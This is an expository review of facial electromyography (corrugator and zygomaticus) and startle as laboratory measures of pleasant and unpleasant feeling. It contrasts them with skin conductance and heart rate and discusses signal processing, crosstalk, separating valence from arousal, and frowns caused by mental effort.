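# Facial electromyography and affect-modulated startle as measures of pleasant and unpleasant feeling

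## Valence, arousal and the limits of skin conductance and heart rate

Facial electromyography (facial EMG) and affect-modulated startle are laboratory methods for measuring how pleasant or unpleasant a person's state is. In facial EMG, electrodes on the skin record the electrical activity of the muscles used to frown and smile. In the startle method, a researcher triggers a reflex blink, usually with a sudden burst of noise, and compares its size in pleasant, neutral and unpleasant states. Both are harder to record than skin conductance and heart rate, which a wristband can record all day. Researchers use them anyway because skin conductance and heart rate mostly reflect how aroused a person is, and give little indication of whether the state is pleasant or unpleasant.

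A roller-coaster ride and a mugging both make the heart pound and the palms sweat, and a wristband would record much the same trace for each. Hartman, Ladwig and Ekkekakis (2021) recount in *Contactless differentiation of pleasant and unpleasant valence* that the physiologist Walter Cannon made this point in 1915. He argued that terror, rage and intense elation feel very different, but the responses of the internal organs seem too uniform to tell them apart. He attributed this to the sympathetic nerves, the branch of the autonomic nervous system that readies the body for exertion, because they discharge to many organs at once.

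### Rating and inducing the two dimensions

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Arousal is how activated or calm it is, whatever its valence. The ride and the mugging are both high in arousal but differ greatly in valence, while boredom and contentment differ in valence at low arousal. In several theories that Hartman and colleagues describe, particular emotions are built on these basic dimensions of feeling. The two dimensions do not fully describe an emotion, since fear and anger can be similar on both.

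People usually rate their feelings with the Self-Assessment Manikin, which has a row of cartoon figures for each dimension. The figures on the nine-point valence row run from smiling to frowning, and people pick the one that matches how they feel. Some laboratories use a finer computerised scale or a slider.

Researchers often induce these states by showing photographs from the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), a library in which each picture has average ratings for pleasure and arousal. *Emotional Reactivity and Regulation in Preschool-Age Children* describes norms collected from men, women and children. A photograph of a shark, for instance, is rated below the midpoint for pleasure and above it for arousal.

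The norms help researchers choose pictures by valence, but the chosen sets may also differ in arousal. The picture set in *Sleep quality and emotional reactivity in patients with borderline personality disorder* is fairly typical. Its 30 pleasant pictures (infants, happy families, landscapes) averaged 8.0 for valence and 5.1 for arousal. The 30 neutral ones averaged 5.0 and 3.6, and the 30 unpleasant ones (spiders, mutilations, dead bodies) averaged 2.0 and 6.0. Because the three sets differed in arousal, with the unpleasant pictures the most arousing, a signal that followed arousal alone would separate them, and a reader could mistake it for a measure of valence.

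### Skin conductance

Sweat conducts electricity, so when the eccrine sweat glands fill their ducts, a small current passes more easily between two electrodes on the palm or sole, and the measured conductance, in microsiemens, rises. Researchers distinguish the skin conductance level, which drifts over minutes, from the skin conductance response, a brief rise in the seconds after a stimulus.

Only sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands, with no opposing nerve supply to lower conductance in pleasant states or raise it in unpleasant ones. Skin conductance therefore indicates how strongly the sympathetic system has fired, but not what triggered it. Anything that prepares a person for vigorous action raises conductance, and both attractive and dangerous things can do this.

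In *Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of the Dimensional Structure of Emotion*, Winton, Putnam and Krauss (1984) showed people 25 emotional slides and found that skin conductance responses were largest at both extremes of rated pleasantness. Bradley, Codispoti and colleagues (2001), in *Emotion and motivation I*, reported the largest responses to pictures of threat, violent death and erotica. Because this relationship is U-shaped, a high reading could come from either end of the pleasantness scale, however precisely it is measured.

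### Heart rate

Sympathetic nerves speed the heart up and parasympathetic nerves, chiefly the vagus, slow it down, so a rise of five beats a minute may come from more sympathetic activity or less parasympathetic activity. Heart rate also rises with movement, because working muscles need blood, and it can change when a person is only preparing to move.

Attention also makes heart rate harder to interpret. The heart slows briefly as part of the orienting response, the body's reaction to something new or important. *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses* uses heart rate changes during picture viewing to measure orienting, but maintains that these changes also differ reliably with valence.

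Other papers go further and class heart rate as a valence measure. According to *What happens to your body during learning with computer-based environments?*, pleasant pictures speed the heart and unpleasant ones slow it. *Combining Physiological and Neuroimaging Measures to Predict Affect Processing* describes a more complicated time course, in which the heart slows immediately and markedly after negative pictures, but slows, speeds up slightly and then slows again after positive ones. The result therefore depends partly on which seconds researchers average.

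Estimates of the size of valence's effect on heart rate vary. In *Reduced Freezing in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Patients while Watching Affective Pictures*, 14 patients and 14 healthy people viewed blocks of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. Valence accounted for about 14 per cent of the variance in heart rate left after removing stable differences between people (partial eta squared = .136). In the healthy group, heart rate fell during unpleasant pictures and stayed low, but the patients' heart rate over time did not differ reliably with valence.

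*Effects of Emotional Context on Memory for Details* found a smaller effect. The heart slowed more during negative picture stories than during neutral ones, with an effect size f of 0.13 (by convention, 0.10 is small and 0.25 is medium). Raters had scored the negative stories at 7.0 for arousal and the neutral ones at 2.9, so either valence or arousal could have produced the slowing. Skin conductance level did not differ reliably between the stories, so even the standard measure of arousal can miss a large difference in rated arousal.

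Two findings count against treating a slowing heart rate as a sign of displeasure. Bradley and colleagues found the most pronounced slowing for pictures of threat and violent death, but also for erotica. And in people with a strong fear of snakes or spiders, a picture of the feared animal tends to speed the heart up. The slowing seems to reflect absorbed attention more than displeasure, and unpleasant pictures hold people's attention this way more often than pleasant ones do.

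### Muscles, heart and skin in the same people

In *Looking at pictures*, Lang, Greenwald and colleagues (1993) recorded heart rate, skin conductance and the activity of two facial muscles while participants looked at 21 colour photographs for six seconds each. The corrugator supercilii draws the brows together in a frown, and the zygomaticus major pulls the corners of the mouth up in a smile. Participants rated each picture for pleasantness, arousal and interest, and the researchers also measured how long they chose to look at it.

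For each participant, the researchers ranked the pictures from 1 to 21 on valence and on arousal, using that person's ratings, and then correlated the ranks with each bodily response. Skin conductance rose with arousal (.81). It also rose with unpleasantness (−.52 with the valence ranks), which the group's pilot sample had not shown. Overlap between the ratings does not obviously explain this, since valence and arousal had a linear correlation of only −.05. The two did have a curved relation (.43), because people found both very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures more arousing.

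The textbook chapter *How many dimensions underlie physiological measures?* summarises the results as showing that corrugator activity fell and heart rate rose as pleasantness increased. Lang and colleagues also put all the measures into one factor analysis, a technique that groups variables that rise and fall together, and found two groups. One contained the facial muscles, heart rate and rated pleasantness. The other contained skin conductance, viewing time, interest and rated arousal. This grouping probably explains much of heart rate's reputation as a valence measure, though Lang and colleagues caution that neither facial muscle change nor heart rate is always a simple function of valence.

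The correlation of .81 describes the pattern across the whole group, and the relation can be weak or absent in an individual. When participants were considered separately, 77 per cent showed a positive correlation between conductance and arousal, but only 33 per cent showed a statistically significant one, even though the threshold was low (a correlation above .37 on a one-tailed test).

### Later tests

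Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, pooled 202 laboratory studies of autonomic responses to emotion. They expressed each response as a change from the resting baseline, in standard deviations. Heart rate rose by 0.49 in fear and 0.33 in happiness, and skin conductance responses rose by 0.61 and 0.50. The confidence intervals overlap widely. Across anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, the average skin conductance response was between 0.45 and 0.61, compared with 0.15 for neutral material.

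In picture studies, an unpleasant photograph usually slows the heart, but fear speeds it up on average in the pooled data, which include films, imagery and other ways of inducing emotion. Even the direction of the heart rate change in an unpleasant state therefore seems to depend on what the person is doing.

Siegel and colleagues then tested whether a combination of signals could distinguish emotions when single signals could not. They trained a pattern classifier to identify the emotion from the full set of autonomic measures, using 241 cases, each the average result from a study sample. It classified 76 correctly, or 31.5 per cent. Since 75 of the cases were anger, labelling every case "anger" would have been about as accurate. The classifier put 26 of the 39 happiness cases into one of the four unpleasant categories, though part of that error arose because most of the data came from unpleasant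 emotions.

This is strong evidence against reading named emotions from the autonomic nervous system, but it bears less directly on valence. Anger and fear are both unpleasant, so even a perfect valence measure would not distinguish them. The meta-analysis also left out facial EMG, partly because researchers generally take the corrugator and the zygomaticus to track pleasantness and unpleasantness rather than specific emotions.

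Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, tested valence and arousal directly. They showed 56 IAPS pictures to 51 people, who rated how each one made them feel. Rated arousal and rated valence each predicted skin conductance responses when used alone, but neither did when both were in the same statistical model, because the two ratings shared the variance that predicted the responses.

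Heart rate did somewhat better. It slowed more for pictures that people rated as more negative, and when the model included both valence and arousal ratings, only valence still predicted it. Cuve and colleagues report the effect as significant at the 5 per cent level, but its t value of 1.94 is slightly below the conventional two-sided cut-off of about 1.96.

They also looked for dimensions common to the ratings and three bodily signals (heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size). The first dimension combined ratings and signals. The second, nearly as large, came almost entirely from the signals and had very little relation to what people said they felt. The researchers suggest that it reflects the orienting response. A classifier using both dimensions sorted new cases into negative, neutral and positive with about 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The test favoured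 the classifier because people's own ratings had helped to build the first dimension.

### A two-part test of valence sensitivity

A valence-sensitive measure must change when valence changes and arousal stays constant, which rules out a pure arousal signal. It must also stay constant when only arousal changes, because a strong reading from a signal that mixes the two could come from displeasure or from excitement alone.

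An experiment can check both with pictures that cross the two dimensions. *Time distortion under threat* used a set of this kind for another purpose: six pictures each of high-arousal negative, high-arousal positive, low-arousal negative, low-arousal positive and neutral content. Comparing negative with positive pictures at the same arousal checks the first condition. Comparing high with low arousal within the negative pictures, and then within the positive ones, checks the second. With continuous ratings, one can fit an equation instead:

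response = a + b × valence + c × arousal

For a valence-sensitive measure, b should be clearly different from zero and c should be close to zero. The method fails when the two ratings are too strongly correlated, because the equation cannot then separate their effects. This happened with skin conductance in the study by Cuve and colleagues.

Skin conductance is poorly suited to separating valence from arousal because it rises with arousal whether a picture is pleasant or unpleasant. Heart rate distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant pictures to some extent, but the effect is often small, and erotica and phobias do not fit the pattern. Facial EMG and the startle blink are better candidates, though separating valence from arousal is difficult with them too. In *Effects of Picture Content and Intensity on Affective Physiological Response*, Bernat and colleagues (2006) found that startle blinks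 and corrugator reactions grew as pictures became more intense, just as skin conductance did. An intense unpleasant picture is usually both more unpleasant and more arousing than a mild one, so this finding alone cannot show which of the two changes enlarged the response.

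## How frowning and smiling muscles follow valence

The corrugator separates pleasant from unpleasant states more consistently than the zygomaticus does, partly because electrodes can isolate it better. When nerve cells signal a muscle to contract, impulses run along its fibres and create small voltages. Facial EMG measures the part of this voltage that reaches the skin. A stronger contraction raises the voltage because more fibres fire, and they fire more often. The voltage is still only a few millionths of a volt, and researchers have to process it in several steps before using it as a score.

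### From electrode to score

To record the corrugator, a researcher sticks two small electrodes side by side just above the inner end of an eyebrow. Another pair goes on the cheek over the zygomaticus, and a ground electrode on the middle of the forehead. *Lecture 6 EMG 2011* (2011), a university lecture on the technique, recommends the placements that Fridlund and Cacioppo standardised in 1986. Sato and Kochiyama (2023), in *Crosstalk in Facial EMG and Its Reduction Using ICA*, spaced the electrodes in each pair 15 millimetres apart, and *Emotional State of Being Moved Elicited by Films* reports a spacing of about 12.

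A differential amplifier enlarges the voltage difference between the two electrodes, typically 1,000 to 20,000 times. Interference that reaches both electrodes equally, such as hum from mains wiring, largely cancels out.

Filters then remove frequencies that come mostly from sources other than the muscles. Loose electrodes, eye movements and blinks produce slow voltages, mainly below 20 hertz, so Sato and Kochiyama kept only the band from 20 to 400 hertz. Raising the lower limit removes more of these artefacts but also some muscle activity, and the best compromise differs between muscles. Gjoreski, Kiprijanovska and colleagues (2022), in *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device*, set the lower limit at 30 hertz for the corrugator and 20 hertz for the zygomaticus.

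The filtered signal swings above and below zero, so its plain average is close to zero however hard the muscle contracts. Rectification solves this by making every negative voltage positive. Smoothing then averages the rectified signal over short intervals. Sato and Kochiyama, for instance, reduced 1,000 readings a second to ten. Gjoreski and colleagues instead used the root mean square, which squares the voltages, averages them and takes the square root.

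People differ in how tense their faces are at rest, so researchers usually subtract the muscle activity recorded just before the stimulus. This baseline period can last half a second, as in Sato and Kochiyama's experiment, or several seconds.

The invented trial below shows how to calculate a corrugator response to an unpleasant picture. It uses five readings instead of the thousands in a real trial.

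| | Filtered voltages (µV) | Plain average (µV) | Average after rectification (µV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the picture | +2.0, −1.5, +1.0, −2.5, +1.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| During the picture | +2.5, −2.25, +1.5, −3.0, +1.25 | 0 | 2.1 |

The score is 2.1 − 1.6 = +0.5 microvolts, a 31 per cent rise over the baseline. Real responses can be about this size. In *Facial mimicry and the mirror neuron system*, corrugator activity changed by an average of +0.50 microvolts when 20 people saw angry faces, +0.32 for sad faces, +0.05 for neutral faces and −0.31 for happy faces.

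Half a microvolt may be a large response for one person and a small one for another, because skin, muscle size and electrode position all affect the voltage. Many researchers therefore standardise the scores within each person:

z = (score on this trial − the person's average score) / standard deviation of the person's scores

A trial score of 0.5 microvolts becomes a z-score of 1.0 for a person whose scores average 0.1 microvolts with a standard deviation of 0.4, but only 0.25 for someone with the same average and a standard deviation of 1.6. Standardisation makes the trials of different people comparable, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly they react. A person whose face hardly moves ends up with the same spread of scores as one who frowns strongly.

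The result can also depend on the length of time averaged and the handling of faulty recordings. Facial responses often peak within a second and then fade, so averaging over eight seconds can hide a brief frown. In a Dutch experiment with 102 people, corrugator activity, measured as a percentage of baseline, was about 43 percentage points higher for a picture of a tumour than for one of a baby. Removing readings that a human checker had marked as faulty halved this difference but made the estimate much more precise.

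### Crosstalk

An electrode on the cheek records the zygomaticus and, more faintly, other active muscles nearby, because body tissue conducts electricity. This pickup, called crosstalk, weakens with distance, but each side of the face has more than two dozen closely packed muscles, and the cheek is especially crowded.

Sato and Kochiyama asked 29 people to frown, smile, chew and slowly say vowels, separately and in combination. They recorded the corrugator and zygomaticus along with two muscles that work the jaw and the floor of the mouth. The corrugator signal rose reliably only when people frowned. The zygomaticus signal rose when they smiled, but also when they chewed, spoke or frowned.

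Some of the extra zygomaticus signal may have been real contraction. Few people can move one facial muscle without moving any others, and surface electrodes cannot easily distinguish a slight tightening of the zygomaticus from activity next to it. In either case, a higher reading from the cheek need not mean a smile. The corrugator measure performed better in this test, but all the distracting actions involved the mouth. Sato and Kochiyama did not ask people to raise their eyebrows, which contracts the frontalis, a forehead muscle close to the corrugator.

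They then tried to remove the crosstalk with independent component analysis (ICA). The method treats each recorded signal as a weighted sum of hidden sources:

recorded signals = mixing weights × sources

Neither the weights nor the sources are known, so ICA searches for weights that make the recovered sources as statistically independent as possible. Chewing, for example, might produce a large signal over the jaw and a small one over the cheek, always in the same proportion, and ICA can isolate this pattern as a single source. Sato and Kochiyama kept the two sources that contributed most to the corrugator and zygomaticus signals, discarded the others and rebuilt the recordings.

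The rebuilt zygomaticus signal was smaller during chewing and speaking, as intended. It was also smaller during smiling, so the method may have removed some of the activity it was meant to keep. Running ICA on rectified signals was another weakness. Voltages from two muscles add at the skin, but this is no longer exactly true after rectification, because positive and negative voltages that would have cancelled both count as positive. ICA therefore reduces crosstalk without guaranteeing a pure zygomaticus signal, and in this experiment it also required electrodes over two extra muscles.

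### The nerve supply of the brow and mouth

Each facial nerve controls the muscles of expression on its own side of the face. According to the usual account, each hemisphere of the brain mainly controls the opposite side of the lower face, while both hemispheres control each side of the upper face. This account is based largely on patients in whom damage to a facial nerve weakens the forehead as much as the mouth, but a stroke in one hemisphere usually weakens the forehead much less than the mouth.

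The corrugator also has a small representation in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs voluntary movement. The mouth needs finer control for speaking and eating. Many researchers infer that people can control their mouths more precisely than their brows, and so find it easier to produce a polite smile than to hide a slight frown.

The anatomy may be less clear-cut than this. Fischer, Hess and Rösler (2005), in *Uncrossed cortico-muscular projections in humans are abundant to facial muscles*, found many connections from each hemisphere to its own side of the face, in the lower face as well as the upper. The mouth therefore also receives signals from both hemispheres, though possibly to a different degree than the upper face.

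Researchers are also revising the idea that lateral areas of the frontal cortex control deliberate facial expressions while medial areas control emotional ones. Freiwald, Prut, Ianni and Vázquez recorded individual neurons in both areas in macaques. The Debrief reports that they found the brain prepared a facial gesture well before the face moved. This does not settle whether the brow is harder to control deliberately than the mouth, and behavioural experiments are more useful for that question.

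*Using facial EMG to track emotion during language comprehension*, a review by van Berkum, Struiksma and 't Hart (2020), describes two such experiments. In one, people classified words as positive or negative by contracting a facial muscle as fast as they could. Those who had to frown for positive words and smile for negative ones were 100 to 150 milliseconds slower than those with the natural pairing. They could still do it, so the corrugator is under some voluntary control, but the words seem to have activated the muscles before people could carry out the instruction.

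In the other experiment, people contracted the same muscle for every word. They were slower to frown at positive words than at negative ones, but the words' valence did not affect how quickly they smiled. This fits the idea that frowning is harder to separate from valence than smiling is, although one difference in reaction time is only modest evidence.

### Activity too faint to see

A few muscle fibres can contract too weakly or briefly to visibly move the skin, but electrodes still detect the voltage. In the 1970s, Schwartz and colleagues used electrodes to record facial muscle activity while people imagined happy, sad and angry situations. Corrugator activity rose during sad and angry imagery and fell during happy imagery, but the changes were hard to see on videotape.

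In the best-known demonstration, Cacioppo, Petty, Losch and Kim (1986) showed 28 people slides of mildly to moderately pleasant and unpleasant scenes while recording muscle activity over the brow, eye and cheek. Muscle activity varied with both the pleasantness and the intensity of people's reactions, although no emotional expressions were visible on video. The result was evidence against the common view among social psychologists that bodily measures could show only how aroused someone was.

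Facial EMG can also pick up reactions to things people do not consciously notice. Van Berkum and colleagues describe an experiment in which other sounds masked spoken words so well that listeners did not detect them. The words' valence still affected the corrugator, though not the zygomaticus. Because participants were unaware of the words, they could not have frowned at them to please the experimenter. But the result also means that a corrugator response can occur without awareness of its cause, and perhaps without any unpleasant feeling the person could report.

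*Unobservable Facial Actions and Emotion* reviews evidence that faint facial EMG signals vary with the intensity of an emotional stimulus and with how social it is, as well as with its valence.

### The response curves

Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo (2003) compared the two muscles in *Effects of positive and negative affect on electromyographic activity over zygomaticus major and corrugator supercilii*. They exposed 68 women to pictures, sounds and written words that ranged from very unpleasant to very pleasant. After each item, the women rated separately how positive and how negative they felt about it.

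Corrugator activity increased nearly linearly with how unpleasant the women found a picture, sound or word, although the effect was smaller for words. For pictures and sounds, zygomaticus activity was highest for pleasant items and low for neutral ones, but rose again for very unpleasant ones. For words, it showed no reliable relation to valence. Valence had a stronger linear effect on the corrugator than on the zygomaticus. A later reanalysis using the ratings themselves instead of their ranks supported these results.

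Because of the curve, a moderately raised zygomaticus reading could come from mild pleasure or strong displeasure, and telling them apart requires another measure, such as corrugator activity. The rise at the unpleasant end could come from grimaces of disgust or pain, which use muscles near the zygomaticus, or from jaw clenching. Sato and Kochiyama found that deliberate frowning raises the cheek signal, which makes this kind of explanation plausible.

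Separate ratings of positive and negative feeling also allowed Larsen and colleagues to examine what happens when people feel both. A single scale from unpleasant to pleasant cannot do this, because its midpoint could mean indifference or a mixture. They found that positive and negative feelings had opposite effects on the corrugator. A simple equation approximates this:

corrugator activity = a + b × negative feeling − c × positive feeling

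If b and c are equal, a film that is equally sad and delightful gives the same corrugator reading as a boring one. The zygomaticus did not show these opposite effects. Negative feeling does not reliably lower its activity, so it may still show the pleasant part of a mixed feeling when the corrugator is at its neutral level.

Some researchers subtract one muscle's activity from the other's to get a single index. This works when the muscles move in opposite directions, but when both rise, as they may when someone is amused by a political opponent's angry face, the index stays near zero despite a strong reaction. Activity in the two muscles is also far from perfectly opposed in ordinary data. *Relationships among Facial Mimicry, Emotional Experience, and Emotion Recognition* reports a correlation of only −.05 between them while people watched moving facial expressions.

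The language studies that van Berkum and colleagues reviewed are consistent with Larsen's results. Valence affected the corrugator in 45 of the 50 experiments with a clear result for that muscle, but the zygomaticus in only 26 of 40. Among the experiments that recorded both muscles, 12 found an effect only in the corrugator and 3 only in the zygomaticus. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and experiments that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

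The muscles respond to more than the emotional meaning of single words. In one reviewed experiment, participants read sentences such as "Mark is furious when …" or "Mark is happy when …". Reading that he was furious produced more corrugator activity, but only if the experimenters had previously presented Mark as a good person. In another, reading about other people's misfortunes increased zygomaticus activity only when the victims seemed enviable, cold and competent. The responses appear to depend on whether the reader sees an event as good or bad, which is closer to what a measure of feeling should capture.

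### Separating valence from arousal

Van Berkum and colleagues describe an experiment that used sentences ending in different verbs to test whether arousal alone affects the corrugator. Very negative verbs produced more corrugator activity than neutral ones within 300 to 600 milliseconds, but the negative verbs were also more arousing. The researchers therefore compared high- and low-arousal words with matched valence and found no difference in corrugator activity. This is good evidence that valence caused the effect, at least for words, which are milder than the pictures Bernat and colleagues used.

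Gjoreski and colleagues tested both valence and arousal by showing 25 short video clips to 38 people wearing a virtual-reality headset with EMG sensors in its lining. On a nine-point scale, arousal averaged 5.9 for positive clips, 6.7 for negative clips and 3.4 for neutral clips. Activity over the zygomaticus and over orbicularis oculi, the muscle around the eye, was higher when people rated a clip as more arousing. Corrugator activity did not differ reliably between high-arousal and low-arousal clips.

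The null result for the corrugator is weaker evidence than it seems, because the high-arousal group included both pleasant and unpleasant clips, which have opposite effects on the muscle. Arousal could have strengthened both reactions without changing the average. The comparison of matched words avoids this problem.

The same experiment is known for reporting a V-shaped relation between facial muscle activity and rated valence. The V appeared in the eye and cheek muscles but not in the corrugator, whose activity fell as pleasantness rose. The corrugator result is therefore consistent with Larsen's straight line, though the correlation was only −.20.

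Even for the cheek, the evidence for a V-shaped pattern is uneven. Zygomaticus activity rose clearly from neutral to positive ratings, with correlations of .41 on the left and .45 on the right. It barely fell from negative to neutral ratings, and neither correlation (−.06 and −.11) was statistically significant. The negative clips as a group still produced more activity than the neutral clips. The V was clearer around the eye, where the correlations on the negative side were −.24 and −.27. This is unsurprising, since people narrow their eyes when they smile and when they wince. In a speech experiment in van Berkum and colleagues' review, orbicularis oculi activity also rose for both a pleasant and an angry tone of voice.

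The design leaves other explanations open. Everyone saw neutral clips first, then negative, neutral and finally positive ones, so any gradual change in the fit of the headset or in people's mood would have affected measurements during the positive clips most. Arousal is a more direct problem because it was high at both ends of the valence scale and low in the middle. A muscle that responded partly to arousal would therefore show a V-shaped pattern of activity across the scale.

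A much larger set of Dutch recordings also suggests a lopsided curve for the zygomaticus. The 585 participants saw a mixture of pictures, words and videos, either in a university laboratory or at festivals, a fair or a museum. Compared with neutral material, positive material raised zygomaticus activity by 0.14 standard deviations and negative material raised it by 0.03. Corrugator activity rose by 0.18 for negative material and fell by 0.20 for positive material. The directions agree with Larsen's curves, but the shifts are small compared with the signal's ordinary variation.

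### Does the corrugator relax during pleasant states?

A straight-line relation implies that the corrugator tightens during unpleasant states and relaxes below its neutral level during pleasant ones. The evidence for relaxation is less consistent. The Dutch recordings show it, and so do the responses to happy faces described above, which fell significantly below the pre-stimulus baseline. *Bodily Reactions to Emotional Words Referring to Own versus Other People's Emotions* reports lower corrugator activity for positive words than for neutral ones in 29 people. People also show less corrugator activity when reading the names of loved ones than when reading neutral names.

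Kaye and colleagues (2016), however, found that the corrugator did not relax in response to pleasant pictures in a sample of 128 people. Gjoreski and colleagues found that corrugator activity differed between positive and negative clips, but not significantly between positive and neutral ones. Small samples cannot explain all of these failures, since Kaye's sample was several times as large as those in the experiments with faces and words.

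One possible explanation is that a muscle can relax only if it is already tense. A pleasant picture may therefore produce a measurable drop in corrugator activity in someone who is concentrating, but not in someone sitting calmly with a smooth brow. Similarly, if people find the neutral pictures mildly pleasant, those pictures may already relax the corrugator, which would reduce the difference between the neutral and pleasant conditions.

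The way researchers scale the signal can also hide relaxation. After trimming the extremes, Gjoreski and colleagues set each person's lowest readings to 0 and the highest to 1. This scale shows whether activity was higher in one condition than another, but not the person's resting level. It also treats the lowest readings as equal, which can hide small drops among them.

Men and women may differ too. In the Dutch recordings, women had about 0.2 standard deviations less corrugator activity than men during positive material, but the sexes did not differ significantly during negative material. Larsen and colleagues tested only women, and 24 of Gjoreski's 38 participants were men. A linear relation between corrugator activity and valence across the whole range may therefore be more typical of women, though nobody seems to have tested this by running the same experiment on large groups of both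 sexes.

A rise in corrugator activity during an unpleasant state is easier to interpret than the lack of a fall during a pleasant one. An unchanged reading could mean that the person feels neutral, that the brow was already relaxed, or that pleasant and unpleasant feelings cancelled each other out.

### Following feelings from moment to moment

People rate each picture or word once, but feelings can change considerably within a few minutes. Golland and colleagues therefore examined whether muscle activity rises and falls with a person's feelings during a film, as did Sato and colleagues in *Emotional valence sensing using a wearable facial EMG device* (2021).

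In the first experiment by Sato and colleagues, 15 people watched emotional films while electrodes recorded activity in both muscles. They then watched the films again and continuously rated how they remembered feeling the first time. Waiting until the second viewing kept the rating task from disturbing the original reaction, but it meant the ratings relied on memory. Average valence during the anger films ranged from 1.7 to 5.7, so a single label for a film is too crude. As ratings became more pleasant, corrugator activity fell and zygomaticus activity rose. Golland and colleagues had found changes in the same directions.

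*Exploration of Emotion Dynamics Sensing Using Trapezius EMG and Fingertip Temperature* (2022) adds continuous ratings of arousal. Changes in rated valence were associated with activity in the two facial muscles, and changes in rated arousal with skin conductance and fingertip temperature. Shoulder muscle activity had no clear relation to either rating, so the link with valence does not seem to be a general effect of muscle tension.

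A within-person correlation is the appropriate statistic for this kind of tracking. The researcher pairs each second of a person's muscle activity with that person's rating and calculates a separate correlation for each person. If the average corrugator correlation is reliably below zero, the muscle tends to follow valence within individuals. Even with a reliable average, the relation can still be weak or absent in some people, as it was for skin conductance in the experiment by Lang and colleagues.

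Group averages can make muscle activity seem to follow valence much more closely than it does, because averaging many viewers' curves cancels out individual twitches and leaves the response they share. This may have happened in the Dutch recordings, where the valence of the material correlated −.77 with corrugator activity and .50 with zygomaticus activity. Correlations that strong are hard to reconcile with shifts of 0.2 standard deviations or less unless averaging had removed most of the variation.

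Correlations are lower when they are calculated closer to the level of individual responses. In *Relationships among Facial Mimicry*, the valence that people reported while watching moving faces correlated −.26 with corrugator activity and .28 with zygomaticus activity, so each muscle accounted for about 7 or 8 per cent of the variation in reported valence. Both muscles' correlations with reported arousal were close to zero (−.07 and .07), which suggests that their activity was weakly but fairly specifically related to valence. People also tend to imitate faces, which may have contributed to these correlations.

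Muscle activity can also fail to match what people report feeling. Homan, Schumacher and Bakker (2022) found that people reported more anger when a politician from their own party looked angry than when the politician looked happy or neutral, but neither muscle showed the difference. The participants may have reported the anger they thought a loyal supporter should feel, or they may have felt anger that did not affect their facial muscles. The recordings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

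Timing also complicates the comparison, because the corrugator can respond to a word in under half a second, while people need longer to notice a change in feeling and move a rating slider. Researchers who don't allow for this delay can underestimate how closely the muscle follows the feeling. They can also overestimate the strength of their evidence if they treat every second as an independent observation. Feelings and muscle tension both change gradually, so neighbouring seconds resemble each other, and a five-minute film provides far fewer than 300 independent observations. Two slow trends can correlate strongly by chance in one viewer, so the consistency of the correlation across people and films matters more than its size in any one recording.

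## Frowns and smiles caused by effort, company and imitation

People frown when reading small print and smile at colleagues they would rather avoid. Corrugator and zygomaticus activity can therefore change with valence and still be an unreliable basis for inferring it. Most picture and word experiments test sensitivity (how often a signal changes when valence changes) rather than specificity (how often it stays the same when valence does), because they vary valence on purpose and give participants little else to do that would move their faces.

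When unpleasant moments are rare, even a sensitive signal can be a poor guide to feeling. The invented figures below compare 1,000 moments of office work with 1,000 moments of looking at pictures in a laboratory. In both settings the corrugator tightens in 80 per cent of unpleasant moments. It also tightens in 30 per cent of the other moments at the office, many of which involve concentrating, but in only 10 per cent of the other moments in the laboratory.

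| | Office | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant moments | 100 | 500 |
| Frowns during unpleasant moments | 80 | 400 |
| Other moments | 900 | 500 |
| Frowns during other moments | 270 | 50 |
| Share of all frowns that mark an unpleasant moment | 80/350 = 23% | 400/450 = 89% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, in which the base rate is the proportion of unpleasant moments:

share = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

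A researcher who validated frowning as a sign of unpleasant feeling in the laboratory and then used it in the office would misinterpret more than three-quarters of the frowns there.

### Effort, confusion and glare

Mental work is probably the most common cause of frowns that have little to do with displeasure. Van Boxtel and Jessurun (1993), in *Amplitude and bilateral coherency of facial and jaw‐elevator EMG activity*, recorded six facial and jaw muscles while people chose between two responses to each sound or visual signal in a steady stream. In one experiment, people worked for 20 minutes at the fastest pace they could manage. Their performance stayed fairly stable, but activity in the corrugator, the frontalis and a muscle of the lower lip rose throughout. In another, the pace increased every two minutes from comfortable to impossible, and activity in the same three muscles increased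 with it. The zygomaticus was inactive until the task exceeded people's capacity.

Someone who has spent 20 minutes keeping up with signals may also be fed up, so these results don't exclude displeasure. In *The face of control*, Berger, Mitschke and colleagues (2020) looked for the effect within a single second. Their participants identified the middle letter in a row of five. The outer letters pointed to the wrong key in rows such as HHSHH and to the right one in rows such as HHHHH. After correct responses, the 47 people with usable recordings had corrugator activity about 0.24 standard deviations higher for the conflicting rows. A second experiment with a different task gave a similar result. In a third, the researchers gave no feedback, and the effect on the muscle was no longer reliable, although conflict still slowed people down.

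Berger and colleagues leave open whether the frown came from effort or from an unpleasant reaction to conflict. The two may overlap, since some researchers think that effort is unpleasant in itself. *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*, a review, adds that people may be anxious about how hard the task is. If either view is right, some frowns during effort would correctly indicate mildly unpleasant feeling. But people also lower their brows in states they enjoy. *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections* lists triumph as one state in which people do this, along with concentration, confusion, scepticism, pain and physical strain.

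Ratings of effort and feeling can help show which of the two causes a frown, but the results are mixed. In *Effectiveness of emotion regulation strategies measured by self-report and EMG*, corrugator activity had a statistically significant correlation with how negative people found the pictures (.20), but not with how hard they found it to follow the instructions (.07). This favours feeling over effort as the explanation, though a correlation of .20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation.

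In *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening*, Schroeer, Biehl and colleagues (2026) asked 24 hearing-aid users to follow a podcast in quiet or against background noise. Corrugator activity rose over four and a half minutes in noise and stayed low in quiet. Participants reported less effort when the hearing aids' noise reduction was on, but corrugator activity did not reliably change, so it did not simply track reported effort. Poor electrode contact over the brow may have hidden a small difference.

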